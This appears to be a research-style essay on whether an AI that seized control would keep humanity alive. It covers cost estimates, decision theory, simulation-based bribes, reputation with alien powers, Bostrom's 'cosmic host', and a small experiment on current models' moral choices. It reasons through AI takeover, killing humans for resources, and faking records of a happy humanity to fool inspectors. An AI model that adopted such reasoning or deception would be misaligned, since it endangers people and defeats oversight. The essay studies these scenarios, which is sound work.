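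Commenters objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. These are fair criticisms of the analogy, but they don't undermine the argument, because Arnault chooses the causes he gives to. Another commenter imagined that a distant successor to today's models would refuse to spare Earth because every model in between would then want an Earth too. A rule that protects makers may require far more resources if it also protects every earlier generation of machines.

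Soares makes a related argument about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, and taking either would kill us. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square meter of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as the same area receives from the Sun in a day. If so, an AI that burned all life on Earth would gain about ten days' worth of the planet's sunlight, once. That is very little, but an indifferent AI has no reason to forgo it if collecting the energy uses less energy than it yields.

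### Would a little concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, disputed the assumption that an AI would be completely indifferent to humans. He estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that to protect the environment, or even to treat fictional characters well. If an AI's preferences are as varied as ours, it could easily have one for keeping us alive. Because the AI would gain so little by killing us, even a faint preference could determine whether it spares us, but that preference could also be for getting rid of us.

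A faint preference for sparing weaker agents may still not be enough, because even a tiny share of the resources an AI could reach can be vast. Suppose an AI that spares the Earth loses a billionth of everything it could reach, and that this is one galaxy of 100 billion stars. If it valued each of 8 billion people as highly as one star, it would take the galaxy. It would spare the Earth only if it valued each person at more than 12.5 stars, or if extra stars mattered less to it once it had plenty.

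The AI might also care about the wrong thing. In another essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that these details would probably be so different in a very different mind that we wouldn't recognize the result as kindness. In his reply to Christiano, he accepted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to act on that by building an improved imitation of us, much as people who protect nature might redesign it to their own taste.

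People developed some kindness towards other species even though evolution never selected for it directly, which offers some hope. Training pushes an AI towards kindness more directly, because the AI learns to imitate people, who are sometimes kind, and is rewarded for seeming kind. However, most of human evolution happened before humans could plan far ahead, whereas developers keep training AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness ever lowers an AI's scores, further training may remove it.

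Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get around to such a small priority. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough.

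After allowing for stronger motives, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth would wipe out humanity at 15%. He raises the total chance of extinction to about 25% when he includes deaths during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead. On average, he expects about half of all people to die. A commenter who shared much of his reasoning put the chance that an AI would have even a slight motive to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15%. These estimates are all guesses, since nobody has built such an AI.

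Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A lead of a few days makes almost no difference to how much AIs as a whole can eventually reach, but it might decide which of them gets it. A single AI in full control might therefore lose almost nothing by taking the time to spare humanity, while an AI fighting an equal might lose to its rival if it did the same.

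### Keeping the makers for an audience

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because it can't rule out meeting another power in space. If it had killed its makers, a power deciding whether to trade with it might find out and conclude that it betrays anyone it no longer needs.

Killing everyone is also irreversible, whereas an AI that keeps people alive can change its mind later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares keeping people alive to keeping an inherited work of art that takes up a dollar's worth of storage space each year. Even an owner who dislikes the work might keep it in case someone wants to buy it one day. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

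Let c be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by keeping its makers, and B the share that others might later add or take away because of how it treated them. Let m be the chance that it meets a power that rewards it for sparing them, and n the chance that it meets one that rewards it for killing them. Keeping them pays if

(m − n)B > c.

If c is a billionth and B is 1%, m has to exceed n by only one in 10 million. But if n is larger than m, the AI should kill its makers even if keeping them alive uses no resources. n could be larger because another power might prefer ruthless partners, or regard an AI that tolerates potential rivals as careless. The argument for sparing needs a reason to think m is larger. One reason is that any power worried about betrayal would want partners who don't betray, but this helps only if the power thinks humans can be betrayed, rather than merely used.

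### Three ways to reason about unseen powers

The AI's conclusion also depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing under uncertainty. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes two standard rules. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best distribution over outcomes, given that you perform it. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best distribution over outcomes, holding fixed everything outside your control.

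Causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory you take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Under evidential decision theory you take only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always find the million.

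Functional decision theory, a newer rule that Yudkowsky and Soares developed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be running or predicting, and recommends the output that would have the best results everywhere. It too recommends taking one box, even if both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that taking both boxes would then certainly get you $1,000 more, so it is the rational choice, even though people who choose irrationally end up richer.

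An AI that followed causal decision theory would spare its makers only if doing so would cause something it wanted, such as a better reception from visitors who inspected the Earth. If it became convinced that nobody would come, or that nobody could find out what it had done, it would lose this reason to spare them.

Under evidential decision theory, an AI can treat its own choice as evidence about other AIs. Suppose that sparing its makers would raise its estimate of the chance that other AIs are cooperative from 50% to 51%, and that cooperative neighbors would be worth 1% of its resources. Sparing its makers would then be worth a ten-thousandth of its resources, or 100,000 times a c of one billionth. But the AI might instead take its own ruthlessness as evidence that it is the kind of agent that survives, which would count against sparing them.

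Functional decision theory gives an AI built on Earth its strongest motive to spare weaker agents. If many AIs across the universe reason in the same way, each is in effect choosing for all of them how the strong treat the weak. An AI that might one day meet something much older and stronger therefore has reason to choose kindness. This holds only if the other AIs reason similarly enough and the stronger power regards the AI's treatment of its makers as the same kind of choice as its own treatment of the AI.

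Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* warns against expecting expansionist optimizers to be friendly. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates with others because it gets more paperclips that way, not because it likes cooperating. Humanity is also in a poor position to bargain. If people build an AI without being able to predict how it will treat them, their decision to build it doesn't depend on whether it chooses to be kind, so any reward for kindness would have to come from someone else.

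We can't assume that a superintelligence would use functional decision theory either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a rule of this kind can be best by its own standard without helping its followers acquire more resources. Competition might therefore favor AIs that reason differently.

### Payment from a more fortunate humanity

Humans who succeeded in aligning their own AI could reward an unaligned AI for sparing humans. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that they run many realistic simulations of worlds in which a young AI has just taken over. They would give the AI 10 real planets if it committed itself to leaving humans alone before it checked whether it was in a simulation. An AI that harmed humans could expect at most a server to run on.

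An AI that had just taken over the real Earth would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. With a chance s of being in a simulation, sparing pays if

10s > 1 − s,

which means that s must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If the future humans offered 1,000 planets, a chance of 0.1% would be enough.

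Soares doubts that the versions of humanity that succeed would have enough resources to buy stars for the rest. He thinks that whether humanity succeeds may already be almost settled. If success would have required 75 lucky coin flips, humanity would succeed in only about 1 in 4 × 10²² versions of our history, and those few survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the rest. Matolcsi finds such long odds hard to believe, and suggests counting from 200 years ago, when much less was settled. Soares also suggests that the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Matolcsi replies that only some of them need to be willing, and that he would be.

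This version doesn't require aliens, but it has the same weakness as the argument about reputation, because someone else could run simulations that reward the opposite behavior.

### Could anyone tell?

Sparing humanity would be a weak signal of an AI's kindness because it would take so few resources. A signal separates kind agents from ruthless ones only if ruthless ones are unwilling to send it. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of an AI's resources, a ruthless AI would do it too if it expected any benefit to its reputation. Giving its makers 1% of its resources would be a much more convincing signal, but the AI would need a much larger reward to make that worthwhile.

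An AI might need even fewer resources to fake good treatment of humans than to provide it. It could kill everyone and fabricate records of a happy humanity, or keep a few people alive and force them to smile for visitors. If other powers expect such tricks, they will ignore the evidence, so the AI has no reason to produce honest evidence. Long-lasting records and open access for inspectors would help, but an AI that controlled the whole Solar System would have had a very long time to prepare for an inspection.

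Powerful AIs might not need such signals, because they could inspect one another's minds directly, or two of them could jointly build a third that both trusted. An AI that expected inspection couldn't improve its reputation by sparing people it didn't care about, since the inspectors would see its indifference. Inspectors who were equally indifferent wouldn't mind. But letting a stranger examine your mind is dangerous if the stranger may be stronger or dishonest, so outward conduct might still affect an AI's reputation, particularly before two powers trusted each other.

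Even a successful signal might not be good for the people involved. An AI that only had to show that its makers were alive could keep them powerless and barely fed while it took the rest of the universe. Some people would consider a long future like that worse than extinction.

### The cosmic host

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers a more general version of this possible audience, the "cosmic host", which is whatever being or group of beings has preferences and agreements that prevail at the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligences, the people running a simulation, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways for one to exist. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

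The host could influence places it can't reach. It might control a region that an AI cares about, and decide what happens there based on how it predicts the AI behaves in the AI's own region. An AI that understood this would have reason to follow the host's norms even if the two never met. Bostrom concludes that we have moral and practical reasons to build AI that will be a good "cosmic citizen", one that cooperates widely instead of insisting on its makers' values.

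Following the cosmic host's norms would protect weaker agents only if those norms do, and Bostrom leaves their content largely open. He mentions several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of free energy. Humanity would have almost no votes if they were allocated by energy.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) adds a distinction between norms and domination that makes protection for the weak harder to explain. A norm lasts because many parties expect one another to comply with it. A rule is domination if the strong can easily force it on the weak and nothing else supports it. Humans couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking a norm, so a norm that protected us would have to rest on what powerful agents expect from one another. We might then be in the position of whales. Australia has opposed Japanese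 whaling, but the whales have no say in what the two countries agree.

### How crowded the universe has to be

*What can we say about the cosmic host* also points out that the low price of preserving humanity probably matters only if the AI thinks it quite likely that other powers exist and care about what happens throughout the universe. In the inequality above, the difference m − n depends on how common civilizations are. Let D be the chance that the AI ever meets another power, and x the amount by which such a power is more likely to reward sparing than killing. The condition becomes

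D × x × B > c.

If x is 0.1%, B is 1% and c is a billionth, D has to be above 1 in 10,000. Most estimates of whether we are alone put the chance of other civilizations much higher than that. Even Tristan Cook's calculation with the self-sampling assumption left about a 15% chance that another civilization exists in the observable universe, although the AI might never be able to reach it. The AI is therefore probably more likely to reject the argument over x than over the rarity of civilizations. It might decide that x is zero or negative because nobody could verify what it did or because nobody cares.

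D would also change over time. An AI that surveyed millions of galaxies and found them empty would have less and less reason to worry about its reputation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests the AI might need millions of years to be sure it was alone, and that by then it would control so much that the Earth's matter would hardly be worth taking.

An AI with more neighbors would lose more by delaying, but not much more. Suppose it has rivals in every direction, each starting a billion light-years away, and that they and the AI all expand at half the speed of light. If the AI starts a month late, it loses about a tenth of a billionth of its territory. Distant rivals therefore give it almost no reason to harm its makers in order to start sooner, though a second AI on Earth might give it a strong one.

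If contact with aliens is hundreds of millions of years away, the AI has to preserve people, or convincing evidence of them, for all that time. It might decide that a few centuries of good treatment and a detailed archive are enough.

### What current models choose

*What can we say about the cosmic host* reports an early experiment on whether beliefs about such powers change the choices of current AI models. Several language-model "delegates", assigned different philosophical outlooks, amended a short constitution, a list of principles for an AI to follow. Another model combined their amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10% chance that the cosmic host and its norms exist and the other a 90% chance.

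The author then tested models given these constitutions on 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had written using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. The dilemmas often set large-scale goals against the welfare of a smaller group of humans. The author sorted the possible answers by whether they favored human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the cosmic host.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favored human welfare. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer, and chose the host's side more often when its constitution assumed a 90% chance that the host exists. The three models had different tendencies even though their companies train them on largely similar human writing. If that remains true of more powerful systems, knowing that an AI learned from its makers won't be enough to predict how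 it will treat them.

Gemini's answers also give reason to doubt that an AI will spare people to please someone greater. In dilemmas designed so that human welfare and the host's norms could conflict, a stronger belief in the host made the model more willing to put humans second. An AI that took such norms seriously would protect its makers only if it thought the norms required it.

The experiment can't show how a superintelligence would behave. The models were answering questions about stories, some of which may resemble fiction from their training data. They had no power over anyone and gained nothing by sacrificing the weaker side. The author plans to follow the dilemmas with a text-based game to test whether the same principles affect what models do.

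A game in which one player can take a weaker player's resources without risking retaliation could test the argument about reputation more directly. Researchers could tell some models that a stronger player might arrive later and learn what they had done, and tell others that nobody ever would. If models spared the weaker player only when they expected a stronger one, that would suggest they were concerned about how the stronger player would respond. If they spared it in both cases, that would be better evidence of concern for the weak, provided they believed the researchers weren't watching.
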